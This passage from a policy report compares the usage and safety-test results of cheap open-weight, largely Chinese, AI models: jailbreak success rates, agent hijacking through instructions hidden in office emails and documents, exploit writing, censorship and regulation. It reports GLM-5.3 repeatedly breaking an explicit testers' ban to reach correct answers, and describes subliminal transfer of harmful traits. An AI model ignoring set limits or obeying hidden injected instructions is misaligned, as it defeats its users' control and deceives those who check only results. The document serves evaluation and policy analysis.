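The polling company Morning Consult carried out the survey for Menlo Ventures in September. The 400 or so respondents together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, so the sample includes some large buyers, but a few of them could considerably shift the shares of individual model families. Menlo also has an interest in finding that companies pay for the most capable models, because it invests in Anthropic. The survey's figures for tokens, prices and spending are consistent with each other, which suggests the arithmetic is right, but they don't show whether the respondents are typical.

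*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses Ramp's payment records to count the business customers that pay platforms offering many AI models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of the customers that spent anything on AI paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) gives 6.1% for July. Some of these firms may use the platforms only for American models, and the figures leave out firms that download DeepSeek to their own servers.

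Ramp's low figure is compatible with Menlo's higher one because Ramp counts firms, and a small minority of firms can produce a large share of open-weight tokens. The median firm on these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, against $10.59 for the median AI-spending business. If the medians were typical and all firms were the same size, the 5.8% would account for nearly 60% of all AI spending. Much of that spending goes to closed models, though, since 96.4% of these firms also pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

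Even on OpenRouter, Chinese models lead in tokens but not in spending. Claude takes the largest share of spending on most kinds of task, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). For writing code, Claude Opus 5.5 had 22% of spending, Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.2%.

### Other countries and scientific papers

The surveys and payment records are American, while OpenRouter's totals combine customers from all countries. None of these sources breaks down use by country. The national figures from Lambert and Brand and from Longpre and colleagues are based on the country of a model's developer, so a download of Qwen in Nairobi counts as Chinese.

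The gap in usage data is most serious for lower-income countries, where a low price should matter most. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud service to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, but gives no numbers. AI Singapore's move to Qwen is documented, but AI Singapore is one institution in a rich country. Cheap models may well have a larger share in Kenya or Indonesia than in the United States, but American figures can't establish that. Even where their share is large, total use could be very small if companies can't afford much AI of any kind.

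Scientific papers provide some evidence of where models are used, because they usually name both the model and the authors' institutions. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) reports a search of 21 million articles for language models used in research, excluding help with writing. Dunivin trained software to distinguish use from a passing mention, and it was correct 89% of the time in his tests. The search found about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used language models.

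Among papers published in the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Qwen appeared in 22%, Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3%. The share using OpenAI's closed GPT models had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Single-family papers give the most useful figures because papers that compare many models show little about which one researchers prefer.

Researchers' use of Chinese models depended heavily on where they worked. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimates that among papers that used only one model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model. Among those with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used an open-weight model from elsewhere. Chinese models can therefore lead a worldwide total without leading in most countries.

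The same could be true of Qwen's downloads. If a large share of them comes from China, the worldwide total exaggerates how far Qwen's defaults have spread abroad. Researchers differ from typical users because they often need to run a model on their own machines and report exactly which version they used. A paper published in 2026 may also reflect a choice of model made a year earlier.

### Which measure matters for a safety baseline

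A safety default has an effect only when a situation triggers it. An ideal measure of use would count how often that happens, and the best available substitute depends on the default.

Token counts are a reasonable measure of exposure to agent hijacking, since an attacker needs the model to read something. However, they exaggerate the exposure of long tasks, because an agent can reread the same text at each step. The agent in the earlier example read 1.05 million tokens while working through a record of 100,000, so a single email with a planted instruction could be counted at every step. The number of outside documents that agents read would be a better measure, but none of the sources above includes it.

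The effect of political omissions depends more on how many people ask about politics than on how many tokens a model processes. A student's question about Tiananmen may use 500 tokens, while a coding agent can use millions overnight without touching on politics. Software work accounts for 40.2% of spending on OpenRouter, according to 刘. OpenRouter's totals are therefore a poor guide to what the public reads about history, even if they reliably show which models write code.

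A model's market share affects the risk from dangerous requests mainly when casual users would give up after a refusal. A determined criminal can download a compliant model whether it has 2% of the market or 50%. For agents acting without supervision, the relevant number is how many tasks they carry out. Token counts measure this only roughly, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same task.

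Spending is relevant mainly to the norm for how much safety work developers do, and has little to do with how often any of these defaults takes effect. A developer that loses revenue to less careful competitors has a reason to economise on safety work. Open-weight models account for only 4% of spending, so they have taken little money from closed developers so far, but they may still affect those developers' budgets by forcing them to cut prices.

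The choice of measure also changes which company's defaults appear to be spreading:

| Measure | Leading open-weight family | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked models, to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| OpenRouter tokens, week to 22 November 2026 | DeepSeek | at least 38% |
| US companies' spending on open-weight models, September 2026 | Kimi | 61% |
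| Scientific papers that use one family, January–June 2026 | Qwen | 22% |

Model size probably explains much of the disagreement. Alibaba publishes many small Qwen models that a student can run on a laptop without paying anyone. Moonshot publishes almost no models below 70 billion parameters, so most people who want to use Kimi have to pay a host. Kimi has 61% of companies' spending on open-weight models but appears in only 0.1% of single-family papers.

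A safety tester who chose the most downloaded family would test Qwen and miss the models on which US companies spend most of their open-weight budget. Even testing the right family may not be enough, because a small Qwen on a laptop and a large one in a data centre can behave differently. Token counts are the best available measure of current use by companies, provided they come from a broad group of buyers and not from one marketplace. Derivative counts are more useful for judging which defaults developers will pass on to later models.

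### Private and government use

A health ministry could download Qwen once, copy it to its own data centre and use it to answer questions from ten million patients. Hugging Face would record one download. OpenRouter would record no tokens, Ramp would record no payment to a model-serving platform, and Menlo's survey of US companies wouldn't cover the ministry. If the ministry's engineers fine-tuned the model and kept the result private, the count of derivatives wouldn't include it either. Yet this installation could affect more people than thousands of the public models on Hugging Face.

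No source here measures how much governments and private firms run these models on their own systems. Lambert and Brand warn that a large installation can count as a single download, and Hugging Face's August report has a similar caveat about private use. This gap matters because the banks, hospitals and ministries that most want control over their data are the least likely to send traffic through a public marketplace.

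Counting them would probably raise the open-weight share, since a customer can't download a closed model and run it where its developer can't monitor it. But OpenRouter and the company gateways also leave out the apps through which people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly, and counting those would raise the closed share. Without figures for either group, neither Menlo's 19% nor OpenRouter's 55% can be used as an estimate of the worldwide share.

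## How cheap models behave in safety tests

The argument about price matters only if cheap models behave differently on safety from the models they replace. CAISI has published tests that bear on this. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it assessed DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese and open-weight. The tests cover safety unevenly, and the V4 Pro assessment that NIST published covers only ability and cost. None of the six assessments covers DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Lindy runs, or V4.1 Flash, the most used model on OpenRouter.

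### Dangerous requests

DeepSeek's early models did very badly. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 worked. Later that year, CAISI tested an updated version, R1-0528, which was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in its evaluation. According to NIST, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, while the US models answered 8%.

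FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without jailbreaks. Its paper *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Attackers with little skill got past the safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A buyer who typed in a few dangerous questions would have concluded that the model was safe. One of the jailbreaks was a public one written for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged.

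For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They gave these to GLM-5.2 first without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. It refused most of them both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got an answer this way might have gained little.

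CAISI then had GLM-5.2 work as an agent on ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The model refused none of them, probably because the tasks describe a technical job and don't mention a victim. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about once in 18 tries. But the safety nonprofit SaferAI also saw no refusals when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

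CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The scores measure whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct. They are evidence of the model's willingness to help, but only weak evidence of how useful its help would be to someone planning an attack.

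Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The network had no defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one.

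The institutes published these results on 23 July 2026, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, so they may have tested K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. If so, Moonshot's own filters did not stop the attacks either.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. A downloaded copy of the model retains that training but doesn't include the screening and monitoring systems.

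*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so this result needs support from someone else. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports some support from Irregular, an AI security company that ran the officially released weights through 13 simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once.

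A model that fails to refuse harmful requests does more damage when it is good at carrying them out. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports an average score of 8.34 out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On seven flaws, GLM-5.3 wrote an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3, released a month earlier, had done this for none of the same 41 flaws in the joint British and American test. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 cost about $679. The test left out other defences that a real browser has, so these exploits alone would not have been enough to take over someone's computer.

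In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 and submitted no work for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings, mostly affecting how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. A less careful tester might have published the first score and called the model harmless. Refusal tests carry a similar risk, because a model that does nothing due to a faulty set-up can look like one that refused.

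### A bare model against a protected service

Some of these numbers come from a flawed comparison. CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek and Kimi models by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, with no filter or monitoring around them. But it used the US models through cloud services, with the safeguards that ordinary customers get, including specialised filters where the developer had set them up. CAISI discloses this and warns that tests of GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service might give different results.

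Testing closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without filters could account for much of a measured gap. Suppose a closed model would answer 30% of sensitive questions without a filter, and its developer's filter blocks four-fifths of those answers, so customers get answers to 6%. An open-weight model that answers 40% without a filter would look nearly seven times worse in a test like CAISI's, but with an equally effective filter it would answer 8%.

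For a firm in Lindy's position, the uneven comparison between a bare model and a protected service is the right one. Before the switch, Lindy's requests went to Claude with Anthropic's safeguards around it. Afterwards they went to DeepSeek's weights with whatever safeguards Atlas Cloud and Lindy had added. If neither had added any, Lindy's customers moved from a protected service to a bare model.

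The comparison is misleading for a firm that buys GLM-5.2 from Z.ai's own service or puts a good filter around it. Such a firm should test the finished product. The comparison is also misleading for anyone who wants to know whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because that requires testing both sides' models without outer safeguards. CAISI was in a good position to do this, since it had versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off for the ability tests in the same report. Refusal rates for those versions would show how much of the gap comes from the weights.

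CAISI tested only what people could achieve by prompting, but determined criminals can also strip out a downloaded model's refusals. Even the bare test therefore makes open-weight models look safer against such criminals than they are.

### Agent hijacking

No attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's 2026 tests, a far better result than that of R1-0528, the DeepSeek model behind the 12-fold gap of 2025. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office, giving 12 combinations of task and hiding place. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on a practice set, picked the one that worked best on the model being tested, and used it in new scenarios.

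CAISI also used software that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so its ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. The US models again had their services' safeguards on.

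These results suggest that an email assistant running GLM-5.2 would resist attacks copied from the internet. It would be less safe against someone who keeps trying new attacks, though probably safer than one running another Chinese model. So a firm that chooses GLM-5.2 probably has less reason to pay for a closed model than DeepSeek's 2025 result suggests.

*Red Lines* (2026), published in June by the Washington think tank CNAS, still cites the older 12-fold difference as part of a national security case against Chinese AI. By then R1-0528, the model behind that figure, was a year old. The figure is a poor guide to GLM-5.2, and CAISI has not published an equivalent for the DeepSeek models that companies now use most.

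### Political content

NIST reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions in four languages and measured the average share of party talking points its answers agreed with. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had changed the questions since September, so the two sets of scores can't show whether censorship rose or fell.

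CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political tests, so there is little systematic evidence on whether the models that firms adopted in 2026 censor political topics. Flo Crivello says Lindy's assistant won't answer his questions about Tiananmen, which suggests that DeepSeek's censorship has continued, but this is one person's experience of one product.

Testing only the downloaded weights may make Chinese models look less censored than they are in daily use. The test would miss any political filters that a developer adds to its own app, just as it would miss filters for bomb-making. A Western firm that runs the weights itself would not get those filters either, so testing the weights alone is again appropriate for that firm.

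Refusing to answer a political question is usually a failure. A student who asks about a massacre and gets no answer is worse off, and the refusal makes nobody safer. A safety score that only counted refusals would reward a censored model for refusing such questions, so tests need to separate requests that a model should refuse from those it should answer.

That line is hard to draw in security work because defenders write exploits too, often to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools for this, and even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can help defenders. A security team might choose GLM-5.2 because it accepted all ten exploit tasks. CAISI's 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose are a better test for a bad default, since few honest customers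 would want help with them, and GLM-5.2 did fairly well on those.

### Generated code and work without supervision

Cheap models write a lot of software, and a model can leave unintended security holes in ordinary code. If a firm changes models, its assistant's refusals change the same day, but any insecure code the old model wrote stays in the product until someone rewrites it.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment measured how well the model could write attack code and fix bugs, but not how often its everyday code was insecure. The security company CrowdStrike tested this for DeepSeek R1 and published the results in November 2025. R1 wrote code with security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing political, and in about 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. An effect like this would be very hard for a customer to notice, because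 the code still runs. But R1 is now an old model, and one company's result for it can't establish that newer Chinese models share the problem.

Irregular's study of GLM-5.3 provides some evidence of how the model behaves when it works alone. The testers hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, GLM-5.3 had used code it remembered from training, which gave it clues to what had changed. No rule forbade this at first. When the testers explicitly banned the model from writing out remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers, Pogorelec reports.

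An office assistant with the same habit might finish a task by ignoring a limit its user had set, and a firm that checks only finished work would count that as a success. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, but Pogorelec does not report how often they broke the explicit ban, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 is worse than the models it would replace.

### Cheap, open-weight or Chinese?

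The CAISI series mostly compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so the effects of nationality and openness are hard to separate. Stanford University's HELM project runs many models through the same tests, which makes it possible to separate them roughly. The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* and *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (both 2025). AIR covers many kinds of dangerous and improper requests, and HarmBench covers harmful requests. A score of 1 is best.

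| Model | Developer's country | Weights | AIR | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | Closed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | Open | 0.79 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | Closed | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | Open | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | Open | 0.55 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | 0.40 | 0.40 |

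On AIR, the four closed models average 0.74 and the four open-weight ones 0.63. Scores differ much more within each group than between the two averages. Alibaba's Qwen scored above Google's closed Gemini, while xAI's Grok, a closed American model, came last on both tests. Llama, an American open-weight model, scored between two Chinese models. Eight models from 2025 are too few to measure the effect of nationality or openness precisely, but the results make it unlikely that either one determines how a model behaves, and the developer seems to matter more.

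An average that includes easy tests can hide a model's weakness on harder ones. On HELM's general safety benchmark, R1 scored 0.87 overall and GPT-5 scored 0.98, which looks like a modest difference. But R1 scored 0.98 on a set of simple dangerous questions and only 0.47 on HarmBench. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, R1 scored 0.95 and the US models scored between 0.96 and 0.99. R1 was therefore weaker on harmful requests without being noticeably better at handling harmless ones.

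CAISI's 2025 evaluation also included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and a cheap closed one, GPT-5-mini. With a jailbreak, the US reference models answered 8% of malicious requests on average, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94%. If that average covers all four US models in the evaluation, gpt-oss answered at most 32%, and probably far fewer, since TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for US models. An open-weight model can therefore refuse most malicious requests even when a common jailbreak is used.

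Paying for a closed American model doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to break. A firm that switches to a cheap Chinese model may therefore give up a great deal of protection if it was using Claude, but perhaps not if it was using Grok.

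These comparisons leave out some important models. HELM's table includes no European developer, so it doesn't show how the open-weight models of France's Mistral compare. The tests also don't cover GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra, the cheap closed models that had become the best buy at many budgets by October 2026. A firm that buys on price could end up with good defaults if these models' safeguards are as strong as those of OpenAI's larger models, but if OpenAI spent less on safeguards to reach those prices, the problem would extend well beyond China.

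### Who runs the tests

CAISI's duties include both judging foreign AI and helping to secure American leadership. Its hijacking and refusal tests are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating them. Still, CAISI has published some results favourable to Chinese models, which makes its findings against them more believable. In its tests, no public hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, and Kimi K2 Thinking showed little censorship in English.

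Chinese researchers have also found American models ahead on standard tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai's Fudan University and elsewhere, compared American and Chinese models. GPT-5.2 ranked first, with 91.59% safe answers on average, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%, according to the project's own summary, *A Safety Report*. Every model did much worse under attack. Because a Chinese university has no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, this result is stronger evidence than another American one would be.

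### Is the gap closing?

Nobody has run the same tests on each new generation of models, so the trend has to be inferred from studies that tested different things. Models had little room to improve at handling plain dangerous requests, since R1 had already scored 0.98 on the simple questions. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models, at least against public attacks, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro still failed almost every time against jailbreaks. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all took on exploit work in the tests described above.

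The best closed models have been improving as well, so a Chinese developer could release a safer model every few months and remain just as far behind Claude. The gap matters less to a deployer than whether the cheap model is safe enough for its product, and GLM-5.2's hijacking results suggest that some cheap models are getting close to safe enough for office work.

The risk of misuse also depends on when open-weight models gain new abilities. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and in its other comparison about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That gives defenders about four to seven months to fix the flaws a closed model can exploit before an open-weight model with weaker safeguards can exploit them too.

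## Who decides how the cheap models behave

In Stanford's tests, a model's behaviour depended more on who developed it than on which country it came from or whether its weights were open. But developers' choices are constrained. Chinese companies have to satisfy regulators at home, every company has to pay for safety work, and some train their models on a rival's answers. Customers and foreign governments also put pressure on developers.

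### Chinese law and political answers

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cover services rather than model weights. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination and protect personal data. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Regulators can suspend a provider that refuses to correct violations.

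The details are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. Before collecting training data from a source, a provider must check a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also filter the data it keeps. To test the finished model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

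The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a provider can't meet it by adding a filter to an uncensored model. The provider has to train the behaviour into the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that behaviour too.

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses to discuss Chinese history would fail this test, but one that gives a forbidden account might fail the other. The easiest way to pass both is to answer fluently and leave out politically sensitive facts.

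None of this applies to weights released abroad. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering a service to the mainland public, so they would not stop Moonshot from publishing a less censored Kimi for foreigners. But Moonshot would then have to train and test two versions, and a Chinese company might hesitate to release an uncensored one under its own name. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the released models have some political discipline built into their weights.

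The standard tells developers to test every language their service supports, so it doesn't explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking much more censored in Chinese than in English. Perhaps regulators care most about what people in China read.

### Chinese law and dangerous requests

The standard gives severe misuse much less weight. Its question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks, which cover political content, violence, pornography and discrimination. Each of the other 14 risks needs only 20. At those minimums, the 17 risks account for 850 of 1,130 questions. The refusal test has to cover only those 17. The full list includes the promotion of terrorism and content banned by other laws, but no category deals specifically with weapons or hacking, so a model could pass even if it helped with every exploit it was asked for.

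An earlier technical document told developers to watch for models that could write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reports that the 2024 draft of China's standard dropped that passage. The draft also didn't require red-teaming, which means trying to trick a model into misbehaving. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, who says China's rules for the most advanced models still don't require regular red-teaming. These rules would let through a model like DeepSeek R1, which did well until someone used a jailbreak.

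Providers do have to monitor what users type for injection attacks, the technique behind agent hijacking, but that monitoring doesn't come with a download.

The standard is formally only a recommendation, but Bit Wise expected it to be binding in practice, because developers submit their test questions when they apply for a licence and the authorities then run their own tests. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, since provincial regulators often demand more than the standard specifies.

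Chinese experts have since paid more attention to severe risks. In September 2025, two bodies under the country's internet regulator published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and flaws that spread from an open-weight model to its derivatives. The framework recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, which would affect every copy of a model. It recommends only better assessment for the flaws that spread to derivatives.

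The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer expect binding rules to remain focused mainly on political content. But the first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. According to China Briefing, a later draft standard on classifying the security of AI applications has a list of risks that mirrors the wider one in Framework 2.0.

In April 2026, China also issued trial rules on ethics reviews. An earlier draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require organisations that create AI models to have a committee confirm that their technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. If the final rules also apply to organisations that create models, they could cover a model released only abroad.

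At least one Chinese scholar hopes that open-weight models will spread rules to other countries. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor who argues that countries adopting the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". His article isn't government policy, and it doesn't show that the strategy works.

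### What safety work costs a developer

Chinese law doesn't prevent a developer from making its model resist jailbreaks, so cost may be a better explanation for weak safeguards. A developer needs staff to invent attacks, computing power to train against them and time to test the result. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable (Fortune, 2026). A safety programme that cost $10 million a year would use up the revenue from about 2.3 trillion output tokens at Z.ai's price, or 200 billion at Anthropic's, before either company had paid for chips.

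An open-weight developer also earns nothing from many of its users, since a host such as Atlas Cloud can run the model without paying for safety work. Competition makes it harder to raise prices. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts twelve Chinese organisations that have trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters, against six in the United States. All twelve have released at least one such model as open weights. Z.ai is already losing money. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable", according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

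Safeguards can also drive away a developer's customers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because the American models it tried declined to help. A developer could reasonably conclude that security teams will choose the model that refuses less. This may help explain why cheap models so readily write exploits. It doesn't explain their weakness to agent hijacking, because no honest customer wants an assistant that follows strangers' instructions. Neglect or a lack of money is a more likely cause of that weakness.

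Low margins can't be the whole explanation. Fortune reported that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, so it could afford a safety team. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse most malicious requests even though it gave the model away, while xAI charges for Grok, which came last on both Stanford tests. A company with other income can pay for safeguards on a free model, but it also has to want them, as OpenAI did because it had a reputation to protect.

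Some Chinese developers have started to charge the hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Alibaba also wants a share of hosts' revenue from its largest Qwen 3.8 model, Webster reports. This money could pay for safety work, but the fees are not evidence that it will.

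### What developers publish

A former State Department official who wants Washington to weaken China's AI industry was too sweeping in claiming, in Just Security, that American developers test their models rigorously and document the results while Chinese developers do neither. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's own researchers rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model, and warned that jailbreaks could get it to produce plans for making explosives. Employees of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, helped write a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models.

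Even so, a buyer often can't learn much from the developer about the safety of a particular Chinese model. Z.ai's page for the released weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives results for 16 tests of ability. Three measure how well the model finds or exploits security flaws. None measures refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking, so a company deciding whether to use the model can't tell from the page how easily an attacker could turn it against the company.

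OpenAI published more about gpt-oss. Before releasing the weights, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve. This was a suitable test because anyone can remove the model's refusals once the weights are public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's best closed model of the time.

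Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signatories commit to giving regulators a safety report on their most powerful models, but the public may see only a summary. Regulators could therefore know much more about Mistral's models than its customers do.

Official Chinese tests have the same limitation. ChinAI reports that CAICT, a research academy linked to the Chinese government, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Most of its published results are anonymous, so buyers can't use them to avoid the worst models, and careful developers gain little from them.

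### What one model learns from another

A developer can also get behaviour from a competitor's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The developer sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest.

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's best public model. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", he wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He gave no details of how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) published *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*.

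China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, pointing to the short time between the American and Chinese releases. Anthropic had released Fable only the month before K3 (Nusca, 2026). That is too short to build a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to collect answers for post-training.

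Jernite and colleagues doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese models' performance, because American companies' own figures show that DeepSeek made modest use of their models. Several of these researchers work for Hugging Face, which distributes Chinese models. Their point is stronger for DeepSeek than for Moonshot. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tracing about 150,000 suspicious exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. The exchanges predate Fable, so they don't prove Kratsios's charge, but they make it more plausible.

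Distillation can carry over a model's tone and some of its caution. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. After training, the models sounded like ChatGPT and produced less toxic text, but they had gained little factual knowledge. So a cheap model trained on Claude's answers might well pick up Claude's tone and its polite way of declining requests.

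A model can also pass on traits to another model trained on its output, even when those traits are invisible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. In another experiment, the model that wrote the numbers had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. A fresh copy trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

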